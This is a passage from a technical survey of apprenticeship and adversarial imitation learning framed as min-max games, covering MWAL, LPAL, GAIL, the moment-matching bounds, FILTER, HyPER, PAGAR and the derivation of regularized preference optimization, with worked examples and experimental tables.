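The table of payoffs for this game has one column for every deterministic policy, but MWAL never constructs it. MWAL only needs to plan for a known reward and compute feature totals, which are also the two computationally heavy steps of the projection method. Syed and Schapire also sketch a version for unknown transitions, which estimates the transitions from the expert's trajectories and assumes that any state-action pair the expert rarely visited leads to a dead state.

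### Why the apprentice can beat the expert

Changing the order of play showed that v* is never negative. It is positive when some mixed policy has a higher total than the expert on every feature. Such a policy is better than the expert for any nonnegative weights.

The designer therefore has to know the sign of each feature, that is, whether more of it is good or bad. A designer who is unsure can include both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature makes v* zero, because a policy that beats the expert on speed does worse than the expert on negative speed. MWAL then imitates the expert, as the projection method does. Using the wrong sign is riskier than including both, because the policy can then earn less than the expert. If speed were harmful and safety irrelevant, with true weights of (−1, 0), the expert would earn −3 and the mixture of A and B would earn −5.

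Syed and Schapire compared the two methods on a simulated three-lane highway, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection method, from the fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, from the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
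| Projection method, from the bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, from the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The bad expert drove slowly and tried to crash, so a better driver could beat it on every feature. The fast expert already had the highest possible speed total, so no policy could beat it on every feature and v* was zero. The theorem guarantees only that the apprentice will match this expert, yet the apprentice had fewer than half as many collisions. This is probably because MWAL's weights never reach exactly zero. Even when nearly all the weight is on speed, the planner chooses the safer of two equally fast policies.

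The last row of the table comes from setting F_E to zero, which changes the objective to worst-case return. The adversary then picks the feature with the lowest total, so the solution depends on where the designer puts each feature's zero point. In this simulator, the collision and off-road features never exceed 1/2, and the speed feature is never below 1/2. Slow and medium driving therefore have the same worst-case return if the car never crashes or leaves the road, so the guarantee does not explain why MWAL chose medium speed.

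### How many rounds it takes

The guarantee follows from the regret argument used earlier to prove the minimax theorem, with individual features replacing the candidate rewards. The weight player's loss in a round is the weighted average of the gᵢ. The derivation assumes that planning and feature totals are exact.

1. By the regret bound, the average loss over T rounds is at most the average of gᵢ for any single feature i, plus Δ = √(2 ln k / T) + (ln k)/T.
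2. In every round the policy is optimal for the current weights, so it beats the expert by at least v* under those weights. The loss is therefore at least ((1 − γ)v* + 2)/4.
3. The average of gᵢ over the rounds is the rescaled surplus of the final mixture on feature i, because feature totals average in the same way as policies mix.

Combining the three and undoing the rescaling shows that the final mixture exceeds the expert on every feature by at least v* − 4Δ/(1 − γ). The same bound holds for every weighted average of the features, including the true reward.

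Syed and Schapire's theorem states that the return is at least the expert's return plus v* − ε if

T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²).

Here ε equals 3ε′ if the planner and the feature totals are exact, the trajectories are long enough and the features can express the true reward. Any departure from these conditions adds to ε. With k = 10, γ = 0.9 and ε′ = 1, the formula gives about 1,036 rounds. The derivation above then bounds the shortfall at 2.76, slightly below the theorem's ε of 3. This is a loose guarantee when returns lie between −10 and 10. Cutting ε to 0.3 takes about 103,600 rounds, because the number of rounds is proportional to 1/ε².

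The number of features has a much smaller effect on the number of rounds. Adding the negative of every feature and a constant zero raises k from 10 to 21, but the number of rounds increases only from 1,036 to about 1,370. The bound for the projection method grows in proportion to k ln k instead of ln k, because the method measures Euclidean distance, and the largest possible distance grows with the number of features. The explicit bound in Abbeel and Ng's proof allows a direct comparison at γ = 0.9 and ε = 3.

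| Number of features | Projection method | MWAL |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 526 | 1,036 |
| 100 | 7,796 | 2,072 |
| 1,000 | about 103,500 | 3,108 |

The projection method has a better bound than MWAL when there are few features, but a worse one when there are many. Both bounds are pessimistic about the number of rounds needed. For example, Abbeel and Ng ran their driving experiment, which had 15 features, for only 30 rounds.

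The theorem also requires (2/(ε′(1 − γ))²) · ln(2k/δ) trajectories from the expert, where 1 − δ is the confidence level. This comes to about 1,200 trajectories for the example with ε′ = 1 and 95 per cent confidence. Abbeel and Ng's bound is k times larger for the same precision, but Syed and Schapire believe the smaller number would suffice for the projection method too.

### Which policy to deploy

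At least one policy in MWAL's mixture meets the guarantee alone, but which one depends on the true reward weights, which are unknown. In the car example, the mixture earns 5 under any admissible weights. Policy A earns at least 5 if the true weight on speed is 1/2 or more, and B earns at least 5 otherwise. In the worst case, either policy alone earns 1 less than the expert, while the mixture always earns 2 more than the expert.

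Deploying the policy from the last round amounts to choosing one arbitrarily. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras, 2021) studies games in which both players use multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate and sample their actions. The players' average strategies approach equilibrium, but their strategies in each round move away from it, and in two-player games they eventually put almost all their probability on single actions. MWAL's policy player does this from the first round, since it plays one optimal policy in each round.

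Instead of keeping or collapsing the mixture, a developer can have a person examine the policies and pick an acceptable one, as Abbeel and Ng suggest. The person needs to examine at most k + 1 policies, because any average of points in k dimensions is also an average of at most k + 1 of those points. Abbeel and Ng chose their driving policies this way, in a simulator with 15 features, for which the limit is 16 policies. Inspection works when people can recognise good behaviour that they cannot write down as a reward, but it depends on the person seeing the situations in which a policy fails.

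### Solving one linear programme instead

If the transition probabilities are known and the task is small enough to write out, a linear programme can solve the same game in one step, without repeated play. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) do this in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, using the programme over occupancy measures described earlier. Here it maximises a number b that may not exceed the policy's surplus over the expert on any feature. The largest b is v*, and the solution gives a single policy.

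In the paper's tests, this method, called LPAL, reached 95 per cent of the expert's return much faster than MWAL. On a grid of 256 by 256 cells with 64 features, LPAL took 589 seconds and the fastest version of MWAL took 1,470. On a grid of 48 by 48 cells with 2,304 features, LPAL took 11 seconds and MWAL took 1,128. The tests ran on a 2008 desktop computer, so only the ratios are informative now.

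In the grid tests the expert was optimal. Syed and colleagues also trained apprentices from three drivers, each optimal for one feature and mediocre for the other two, and scored the apprentices under 10,000 randomly drawn sets of weights. MWAL found better policies when it learned from these drivers.

| Expert is optimal for | Expert's score | LPAL | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
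| Avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

If the weights summed to one, the average score could not exceed 6.67, so they must be on another scale, and only comparisons between the scores are meaningful.

The two methods have the same guarantee, so the theory does not predict this difference. No policy could beat these experts on their best feature, so v* was zero, as with the fast driver in the earlier experiment. Any policy that matches the expert on that feature and does no worse on the others solves the linear programme. Syed and colleagues describe LPAL's weakness as a failure to break such ties well. A second linear programme could break them by holding b at its maximum and maximising the sum of the feature totals. Syed and colleagues recommend LPAL for large state spaces, for many features or when a single readable policy is important,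 and MWAL when the expert may be far from optimal. MWAL is also the natural choice when the developer has a planner or simulator but no explicit table of transitions.

### Rewards consistent with an expert

*Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) uses the expert only to rule out rewards, whereas MWAL and LPAL use the expert as a baseline. It keeps every weight vector under which the expert is within ε of optimal, then maximises the worst-case return over those vectors.

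They illustrate the difference with two routes. The expert takes the top route, which earns 100 under one reward and 70 under another. The bottom route earns 90 under both. With ε = 25, both rewards are consistent with the expert, who gives up at most 20. Apprenticeship learning keeps to the top route, because the bottom one loses 10 to the expert under the first reward. Maximising worst-case return selects the bottom route, which raises the worst case from 70 to 90. (Minimising worst-case regret would mean taking the bottom route two thirds of the time.)

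The example allows only the two rewards and their averages. The method needs some restriction like this because the zero reward is consistent with any expert.

A set of rewards, defined by limits on the weights, can be reused in any environment with the same features, whereas a target for the feature totals is useful only in the environment where the expert acted. Several experts in different environments can each contribute limits on the same weights.

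Multiplicative weights is impractical for this reward set because the algorithm has to store and update a number for every option the adversary might need. In MWAL those options are the k single features. A set defined by an expert's behaviour can have exponentially many corners, and any of them could be the worst reward for some policy. Even a box in which each of 25 weights lies between −1 and 1 has more than 33 million corners.

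Huang and colleagues get around this by using the planner to test whether weights w are consistent. They find the optimal policy for w. If it beats the expert by more than ε, w is inconsistent, and that policy's feature totals give a linear inequality that w violates. The ellipsoid method needs only this test. It surrounds the possible solutions with an ellipsoid, tests the centre, cuts away the half that the violated inequality rules out and encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid. This finds the exact max-min policy in polynomial time, but it is slow in practice because the procedure runs the ellipsoid method again inside each step.

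Their faster algorithm, follow the perturbed leader, goes back to repeated play. In each round the policy player adds up all the weights the adversary has chosen so far, adds a small random vector, and plays the optimal policy for the result. The adversary adds up all the feature totals so far, adds its own random vector, and chooses the consistent weights that give the lowest return. Each player solves one linear problem per round and never lists its options. Both are no-regret learners, and with probability at least 1 − 2ξ the worst-case return of the average policy falls short of the max-min value by at most

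k² (6 + 4√(ln(1/ξ))) / √T.

With 10 features and 90 per cent confidence, bringing this bound down to 1 takes about 1.7 million rounds. In practice, the algorithm appeared to converge much sooner. On a 50 by 50 grid with 25 features, it took 325 rounds and just under an hour on a desktop computer. Huang and colleagues also prove a version of the bound for planners that are only approximately optimal.

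In one experiment, the expert crossed a 10 by 10 grid with four types of terrain, and the learner then crossed a 50 by 50 grid that also contained a fifth type. The max-min policy avoided the unfamiliar terrain completely and otherwise favoured the same types as the expert. When moves sometimes went in a random direction, it kept further away from the unfamiliar terrain but occasionally ended up on it. The comparison policy used a random guess for the fifth terrain's reward, which is a weak baseline, so the experiment shows that the method is cautious but not how it compares with other cautious methods.

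In another experiment, a cart had to balance a pole on a track with two marked zones, a blue one worth −2 per step and a yellow one worth +2. An expert who had encountered only the blue zone stayed out of it. Given data from this expert alone, the learner cautiously avoided both zones and so missed the yellow zone's reward. When the researchers added data from a second expert, who had encountered only the yellow zone, the learner moved further toward that zone.

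### Adding a prior belief about the reward

Known signs give a learner one reason to depart from a poor expert. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, supply another, a rough guess r̂ at the whole reward function. They write the problem with costs, which are negative rewards. In terms of rewards it is

min over r, max over π, of J(π, r) − J(π_E, r) + α‖r − r̂‖²,

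where ‖r − r̂‖² is the sum of squared differences over state-action pairs and J again includes the factor 1 − γ. The adversary may choose any reward between −1 and 1 for each pair, without a list of features, but pays for moving away from the guess.

A short calculation shows what α does. If the limits of −1 and 1 do not bind, the adversary's best reply to occupancy measure μ is r̂ − (μ − μ_E)/(2α), which lowers the reward wherever the apprentice goes more often than the expert. Putting this back into the objective leaves the policy to maximise

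⟨μ − μ_E, r̂⟩ − ‖μ − μ_E‖² / (4α).

The first term is the policy's advantage over the expert under the guessed reward, and the second penalizes behaving differently from the expert. As α increases, the method moves from imitating the expert to finding a policy that is optimal for the guessed reward. Unlike MWAL, it can therefore do worse than the expert if the guess is wrong. Junca and Leiva leave open how to choose α.

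They tested it on a shop that can hold up to 15 units of stock. The true costs were 0.5 to hold a unit and 3 to order one. The expert acted as if these costs were 8 and 5, and so kept too little stock. The guess was 2 and 4. With α = 0.1, the learned policy matched the optimal one except at the five highest stock levels, where it ordered one or two units. In another test the guess was the true reward, and the learned policy beat the expert at every α they tried. That result is less informative, because optimising the guess alone would have given the optimal policy.

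In one experiment on a grid with obstacles, the guess at the reward marked only half of the obstacles and goals. With α at 0.001 or 0.005, the learned reward was closer to the true one than with no guess, but the policy was almost the same as the one learned with α = 0. The penalty in the formula above is large when α is this small, so the policy stays close to the expert even as the estimated reward improves.

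Their algorithm also plays the game repeatedly. It samples state-action pairs, adjusts the reward by small gradient steps and the occupancy measure by multiplicative ones, and returns the averages. Dropping the features requires more computation. MWAL's bound on the number of rounds depends on the number of features, not the number of states, while this algorithm's bound grows with the cube of the number of states whenever α is above zero.

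## Imitating an expert with a neural reward function

When the reward is built from a list of features, the adversary can only penalize differences that those features measure. If the list leaves out following distance, an apprentice driver can match the expert on every feature and still tailgate. Ho and Ermon point out that apprenticeship learning with a restrictive list generally fails to imitate the expert unless someone designs the features very carefully. A neural network can pick up such differences without a list. But a network that can represent any reward can also represent its negative, so training can no longer be relied on to produce a policy that beats the expert, and the goal becomes matching the expert. A network also breaks the convexity that the guarantees for linear rewards depend on.

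### Why maximum entropy is a robust choice

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the starting point for most of this work, solves a min-max problem:

min over r, max over π, of J(π, r) + H(π) − J(π_E, r).

H(π) is the causal entropy of the policy, the average of −log π(a | s) over the state-action pairs the policy visits, and is larger for more random policies. Under the chosen reward, the expert scores well compared with the best policy for that reward. The entropy term selects among the many policies that would explain the data equally well. In the original version, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so a trajectory whose total reward is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely.

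*Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Bashiri, Ziebart and Zhang, 2021) derives the entropy term from a game in which the adversary picks a policy for the expert rather than a reward. The adversary may pick any policy whose feature totals match those of the demonstrations, and the learner minimizes its loss in predicting that policy. If the loss is the negative log probability the learner assigns to the expert's trajectory, the solution is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers of the constraint on the feature totals.

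Suppose an expert has three routes to work, two of which pass a petrol station, and the data show only that the expert passes it 80 per cent of the time. The maximum-entropy policy gives the routes probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Its expected loss is 1.05 however the expert divides the 80 per cent between the two routes. A learner that guessed 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 would have a loss of 2.16 if the expert always used the third route to pass the station.

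Other losses, such as the distance between the learner's and the expert's positions on a grid, give different robust policies. An earlier algorithm for this game added deterministic policies one at a time and could need exponentially many. For losses that add up over state-action pairs, Bashiri and colleagues rewrite the game as a convex problem over the probabilities of those pairs at each step. This cut training time from 30 seconds to 1.6 on the smallest of six grid problems and from 4,970 seconds to 881 on the largest, with nearly the same loss.

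Bashiri and colleagues also tested the robust method on a simulated three-lane highway with demonstrations from a deliberately noisy driver. Abbeel and Ng's projection method got worse as the number of demonstrations grew, while the robust method did well on both the original highway and four new ones. For a fair comparison with methods that produce deterministic policies, they computed an ordinary optimal policy from the learned reward weights, so the test measures the quality of the reward rather than the robust policy. The method needs a state space small enough to write out, so it does not extend directly to networks.

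### Fitting a reward is the same as matching the expert

A flexible reward function can overfit a small set of demonstrations, so Ho and Ermon add a convex penalty ψ(r), called a regulariser. They work with costs; in terms of rewards and occupancy measures, the payoff is

L(μ, r) = H(μ) + ⟨μ − μ_E, r⟩ + ψ(r).

Inverse reinforcement learning finds the reward r̃ that solves the min-max problem, and ordinary reinforcement learning with the same entropy bonus then finds a policy for r̃. Ho and Ermon prove that the resulting policy is the one that maximises

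H(π) − ψ*(μ_E − μ), where ψ*(x) = max over r of ⟨x, r⟩ − ψ(r).

The function ψ* is the convex conjugate of ψ. It measures how far the learner's occupancy measure is from the expert's, in a way that depends on the choice of ψ. The proof has five steps.

1. L is concave in μ, because entropy is concave in the occupancy measure and the other terms are linear or constant. The achievable occupancy measures form a convex, compact set.
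2. L is convex in r, because ψ is. The set of all reward functions is also convex, so Sion's conditions hold and the order of play can change.
3. Let μ* solve the max-min problem. Then μ* and r̃ form a saddle point, so μ* is a best response to r̃.
4. Entropy is strictly concave, so r̃ has only one best response. Reinforcement learning on r̃ must therefore find μ*.
5. In the max-min problem, minimising over r first turns the last two terms of L into −ψ*(μ_E − μ).

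The first two steps require convexity, and the fourth requires strict concavity. Ho and Ermon stress that ψ must be convex in the values of the reward, not in the parameters of a network. That makes the condition on ψ easy to meet, but the theorem also assumes that the adversary can choose any reward function. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), which extends imitation to several agents, likewise states the change of order for an unrestricted set. A restricted set would also work if it were convex, but the reward functions that a network of fixed size can represent usually don't form a convex set, so training such a network only approximates the ideal that the theorem describes.

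| Penalty on the reward | What the policy minimises, apart from the entropy bonus |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing else; it must match the expert's occupancy measure exactly |
| α‖r‖² | ‖μ − μ_E‖² / (4α) |
| Zero inside a convex reward set, infinite outside | The worst-case shortfall from the expert over that set |
| The penalty used in generative adversarial imitation learning | The Jensen-Shannon divergence from the expert |

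Without a penalty, the learner would have to avoid every state-action pair missing from the demonstrations, which in a large environment is nearly all of them. The third penalty gives apprenticeship learning with an entropy bonus, so the linear methods are special cases.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon wanted a penalty that allows any reward function but adapts to the data. Theirs requires rewards to be positive and averages r − log(1 − e^(−r)) over the expert's state-action pairs. If we write D = e^(−r), the adversary's problem becomes

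max over D of E_π[ log D(s, a) ] + E_πE[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ],

which is the usual objective for training a classifier. D is the estimated probability that a state-action pair came from the learner and not the expert, and the reward is −log D. The best classifier is D = μ/(μ + μ_E). If the learner visits a pair three times as often as the expert does, D is 0.75 and the reward is 0.29. If the expert visits it three times as often as the learner, D is 0.25 and the reward is 1.39. Substituting the best D into the objective gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence minus a constant. This divergence is zero only when the two occupancy measures are equal.

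The resulting algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), is named after generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images that a classifier mistakes for real ones. In each round, the learner collects trajectories with its current policy, the classifier takes a gradient step to better distinguish them from the expert's, and the policy takes a step towards higher reward. Limiting the KL divergence between successive policies keeps noisy gradient estimates from changing the policy too much.

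Once the learner matches the expert, the best classifier outputs 1/2 everywhere and the reward is 0.69 for every state-action pair. Every policy is optimal under a constant reward unless there is an entropy bonus, which Ho and Ermon used in only one of their nine tasks. GAIL therefore produces a trained policy, but its final reward function cannot be used to train a new one.

In the experiments, all methods trained policy networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. The demonstrations were snippets of about 50 steps from an expert trained on the true reward. The table compares GAIL with behavioural cloning, which learns to predict the expert's action in each recorded state, and with a method that uses a version of Syed and Schapire's linear reward class.

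| Simulated robot | Demonstrations | Expert | Behavioural cloning | Linear reward | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 1,008 | 4,516 |
| Ant | 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −5,744 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,096 | 10,201 |

On Ant, the linear reward did far worse than choosing actions at random, which scored −70. GAIL was not always the best method. With four demonstrations on Reacher, a robot arm task, it scored −67, while behavioural cloning scored −11. GAIL also needed 25 million steps in the environment for Ant and 75 million for Humanoid, roughly as many as training the expert from the true reward had taken.

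### What the learner can observe

GAIL compares whole trajectories, which requires an environment to practise in. Other imitation methods work from recordings alone, or ask the expert for corrections. In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy and colleagues describe all of them as games against an adversary who picks a function f, and bound how far the learner can fall short of the expert in each. For a task of T steps, the three payoffs are

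- U₁ = (1/T) · ( E_πE[ Σ f(s, a) ] − E_π[ Σ f(s, a) ] ),
- U₂ = (1/T) · E_πE[ Σ ( f(s, a) − f(s, π) ) ],
- U₃ = (1/T) · E_π[ Σ ( f(s, π_E) − f(s, a) ) ],

where f(s, π) is the average of f over the actions that π would take in state s. In U₁, f stands for a reward function. In U₂ and U₃ it stands for an action value, the total reward that follows from taking an action in a state. U₂ compares actions in the states that the expert visited, so recordings are enough. U₃ compares actions in the states that the learner visits, so somebody has to ask the expert what to do there.

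Each payoff comes from an exact formula for the learner's shortfall, with the unknown reward or action value replaced by the worst function in a class. If training brings the worst-case payoff down to ε, undoing the scaling of f gives the bounds below. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the largest possible shortfall over 100 steps is 200.

| Comparison | Practice in the environment | Questions to the expert | Bound on the shortfall | With T = 100 and ε = 0.01 |
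|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards along whole trajectories (U₁), as in GAIL | Yes | No | 2εT | 2 |
| Actions in the expert's states (U₂), as in behavioural cloning | No | No | 2εT² | 200 |
| Actions in the learner's states (U₃), as in DAgger | Yes | Yes | εHT | H |

In this example, the bound for recordings alone does not rule anything out. The recoverability constant H is the most that one action can change the total reward if the expert takes over afterwards. It is roughly the number of steps the expert needs to recover from a mistake.

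Swamy and colleagues use two small environments to show what H means. In LOOP, the goal is to spend time in one state, but a learner can enter another state that the expert never visited. An imitator trained only on recordings has no data there and may keep making mistakes until the episode ends. The expert would get back in one step, so H is 1. A learner that can ask for corrections therefore has a bound of 1.

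In CLIFF, one wrong action leads to a state with no way back, where the learner loses 1 per step. H is then at least 100, so asking the expert gives a bound no better than 100. Suppose a learner trained on recordings always takes the wrong action at the first step and would copy the expert perfectly at the other 99. Its average error on the expert's states is 0.01, but it falls immediately and loses 100. Comparing whole trajectories would reveal the problem, because the learner spends 99 steps in a state the expert never enters.

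Comparing trajectories detects such errors but doesn't make them easy to avoid. A learner in CLIFF that takes the wrong action 1 per cent of the time at every step spends, on average, about 37 of the 100 steps at the bottom. It must make mistakes far less often to bring ε down to 0.01 in U₁. Comparing trajectories also makes the search harder. A tree with two actions per step and 20 steps has about a million possible trajectories, whereas matching actions in given states takes 20 choices between two actions.

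### Which player should change slowly

There are two standard ways to find an equilibrium of these games. In the primal approach, the policy changes gradually, and in each round the adversary finds the worst reward for it. In the dual approach, the reward changes gradually, and in each round the learner finds the best policy for it. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is usually dual, as is MWAL, which changes its feature weights gradually. Swamy and colleagues class GAIL as primal, although in practice both of its networks take gradient steps. One of their own algorithms approximates the primal approach by giving the adversary a higher learning rate than the policy.

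The primal approach makes it easier to decide which policy to deploy. In each round, the adversary's best response shows the current policy's worst-case shortfall from the expert. If the policy is a no-regret learner, the average of these shortfalls is at most its average regret, because the expert's own policy would have had a shortfall of zero in every round. The developer can therefore keep the policy with the smallest shortfall, which is no larger than the average.

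Swamy and colleagues note that in the dual approach, the policy typically shifts rapidly as the reward changes instead of settling. The developer can either deploy the mixture of all the policies, which is inconvenient, or add an entropy bonus or KL penalty so that a single policy is enough.

### Reducing the cost of reinforcement learning

Either way, the learner has to solve a reinforcement learning problem while the adversary keeps changing the reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove that with A actions and T steps, both approaches may need on the order of A^T interactions with the environment. The difficult case is a tree with a reward at only one leaf, which the learner can find only by trying the branches. Taking small gradient steps, as GAIL does, spreads this search over many rounds but does not avoid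 it.

The demonstrations show which states a good policy visits, but the search does not use this information. Swamy and colleagues therefore start practice runs from states in the demonstrations, so the learner only has to work out what to do from there. The number of interactions per round then grows with T³A² instead of exponentially. The drawback is a shortfall of order εT², as with recordings alone, because the learner may reach states that the expert never did. Their practical algorithm, FILTER, starts a run from a demonstration state with probability α and otherwise starts normally.

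Each method learned from 25 demonstrations of simulated robots, and the learner's action was sometimes replaced with a random one to make the task harder. FILTER learned faster than an improved version of GAIL on four of five tasks. Resetting half the time worked best for walking robots, which also have to get moving from a standstill, and resetting every time worked best in a maze.

A real robot cannot jump to an arbitrary state. Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid resets by asking less of the learner. The expert is often not optimal for the adversary's reward, so finding the best policy for it can mean exploring places the expert would never go. They show that it is enough to do as well as the expert on average over the rounds:

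1. The mixture's shortfall under the true reward is at most its shortfall under the worst fixed reward.
2. Because the adversary is a no-regret learner, that is at most the average shortfall under the rewards it actually chose, plus T times its average regret.
3. If the learner kept up with the expert on average under those rewards, only the regret term remains, and it shrinks to zero with more rounds.

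The first algorithm, HyPE, trains on a mixture of the learner's and the expert's experience. The second, HyPER, also learns a model of the environment and performs the resets inside it. On simulated walking robots with 64 demonstrations, both reached the expert's level faster than earlier methods. HyPER ran for 150,000 steps in the environment, compared with a million for the others.

A harder test had a four-legged robot cross a large maze. FILTER and the other interactive methods from earlier work scored zero, and HyPE on its own did worse than behavioural cloning. HyPER did better than behavioural cloning, and it reached behavioural cloning's level with about a tenth of the interaction that HyPE needed when allowed real resets. FILTER had done well on this kind of maze in its own paper, but Ren and colleagues explain that those runs had also trained on the expert's data. The expert's actions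 therefore seem to matter here, not just the states the expert visited.

Two other papers also reuse the expert's data. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) optimises the policy with a method that assigns low values to unfamiliar behaviour, and adds new practice data each round. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) also uses the expert's next action to estimate how valuable the expert's states are. These methods make imitation more efficient, but they still train the policy to match the expert under whatever reward the adversary chooses.

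### When the best-fitting reward misses the task

The reward that best explains the demonstrations may not capture what the expert was trying to do. *PAGAR* (Zhou and Li, 2023) gives an example in which a policy has to visit two places within five steps, each with a probability of at least 50 per cent. To succeed, it must choose a particular first action between 50 and 70 per cent of the time. The learner considers every weighted average of two rewards, one for each place. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning puts all the weight on the reward for one place. The optimal policy for that reward always takes the same first action and reaches the other place less than 25 per cent of the time.

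PAGAR, short for Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward, is the minimax-regret method with an antagonist policy described earlier. Its reward set contains every reward whose fit to the demonstrations is at least δ. In the example, the best fit is about 2.8, and the minimax-regret policy succeeds for any δ below 1.1 because it has to do reasonably well at visiting both places. The method's weak point is the choice of δ. Zhou and Li advise keeping the gap between δ and the best fit no larger than the range of returns that successful policies earn. That range depends on the task, which the learner doesn't know. In their 2024 paper, they treat the size of the set as something to adjust by trial and error.

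Their main tests used small mazes in which the learner sees only the area in front of it and objects move between episodes. With ten demonstrations, and even with one, PAGAR learned good policies from less experience than the methods it built on. PAGAR also did best in the transfer test mentioned earlier, where the demonstrations came from a maze with one wall and the learner practised in mazes with more walls or with four rooms. Zhou and Li expect their theory to apply more easily to tasks like these, where a policy either succeeds or fails. On HalfCheetah, where success is a matter of degree, PAGAR matched GAIL's performance in about half as many iterations, although each iteration trains two policies instead of one.

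### Why adversarial training can be unstable

Training two networks against each other can also fail to converge. Suppose the expert's total on a single feature is 0, the learner's is x, and the adversary chooses a weight w, so the learner's advantage is w · x. The saddle point is at x = w = 0. If at each step the learner adds 0.1w to x while the adversary subtracts 0.1x from w, the pair (x, w) spirals away from the saddle point. After 1,000 steps it is about 145 times as far away as when it started.

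A method called optimism fixes this problem in the simple game. Each player steps along twice its current gradient minus its previous one, which anticipates the opponent's next move. From the same starting point, the players are then less than 1 per cent of their initial distance from the equilibrium after 1,000 steps. Swamy and colleagues used a version of this method to train both players in their experiments, so that the last policy would be usable. They also changed the classifier's loss, added a penalty on its gradients and used a more efficient policy optimiser, so their results do not isolate the benefit of optimism.

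Neural networks lack the linear structure that makes this fix work in the example. Ren and colleagues tracked GAIL-style training over its first 100,000 steps and found that as the policy improved on one reward, the adversary kept switching to another that exposed a new difference between learner and expert, and the gap widened again.

Training can also converge to a poor local solution, which is harder to notice. When the classifier can no longer distinguish the learner from the expert, the learner may have matched the expert, or the classifier may have stopped improving too early. The primal method for choosing a policy has the same weakness, because it relies on the adversary finding the worst reward in every round. If the adversary doesn't find it, the measured shortfall is too small.

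None of the theorems above guarantees that the last policy produced by two networks is close to an equilibrium. Ren and colleagues prove their bound for the mixture of all the policies, but their algorithms return the single policy that does best on validation data.

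## Fitting a pessimistic reward to preference data, then optimising it

If solved directly, the penalised game that Zhan and colleagues suggested requires refitting a reward model whenever the policy changes. Liu, Lu and colleagues turn a version of this game into a single loss, and training on it takes no more compute than an ordinary preference method. Their method, Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), is the clearest example of how changing the order of play can make a max-min problem practical to solve.

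### From a game to one loss

The problem they want to solve is

max over π, min over r in R, of η · [ J(π, r) − J(π_base, r) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ] + L(r).

L(r) is again the Bradley-Terry loss per comparison, and η > 0 weighs the policy's score against the fit to the data. The baseline cancels the undetermined constants, as before. The derivation depends on the KL penalty, which the earlier game did not have.

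1. Change the order of play, so that the adversary chooses r first and the policy responds.
2. Solve for the policy. Let Z_r(x) be the average of exp(r(x, y)/τ) over responses y from the reference policy, and let π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z_r(x). For any policy π, the KL-penalised reward on prompt x equals τ log Z_r(x) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_r). The last term is zero if π = π_r and lowers the score otherwise, so π_r is the only best response.
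3. Put its score back into the objective. With y₀ drawn from the baseline policy, the adversary now minimises η · E[ τ log Z_r(x) − r(x, y₀) ] + L(r).
4. Take logarithms in the formula for π_r, which gives r(x, y) = τ log( π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + τ log Z_r(x).
5. Substitute this for r. In the first term log Z_r(x) cancels, leaving −τ log π_r(y₀ | x) plus a constant. It cancels in L(r) too, because the loss uses only differences between responses to the same prompt.

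The reward has disappeared, and what remains is a loss for the policy:

ητ · E[ −log π(y₀ | x) ] − (1/n) Σ log σ( τ log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − τ log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ).

The sum over comparisons is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same closed-form policy and substitution, but has no adversary. The term before the sum is an imitation loss, which trains the policy to give the baseline's responses.

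A developer could also stop at step 3, fit the pessimistic reward and then run reinforcement learning on it. The obstacle is estimating Z_r(x). With rewards between 0 and 1 and τ = 0.05, a response with reward 1 that the reference policy gives once in a million tries adds about 485 to Z_r(x), while all the responses with reward 0 together add at most 1. An estimate from a few hundred samples would almost certainly miss the high-reward response. Writing the loss in terms of the policy avoids the need to estimate Z_r(x).

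Pessimism leads the policy to imitate the baseline. The adversary looks for a reward under which even the best policy hardly beats the baseline. Such a reward has to rate the baseline's responses highly, so the best policy under that reward gives those responses often.

### What the imitation term changes

Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline. DPO already computes their log-probabilities, so the imitation term needs no extra computation. For each pair, a gradient step raises log π(y_w | x) with weight τ(s + η) and lowers log π(y_l | x) with weight τs, where s is the probability of the wrong ranking under the policy's implied reward. At the start of training s is 1/2, so with η = 0.005, the value in the paper's experiments, the weights differ by only 1 per cent. When s falls to 0.005, the preferred response has twice the weight of the rejected one.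 The imitation term therefore has the largest relative effect on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly.

Without it, only the gap between the two log-probabilities matters. Both can fall, as long as that of the rejected response falls faster, and the lost probability then goes to responses that nobody compared.

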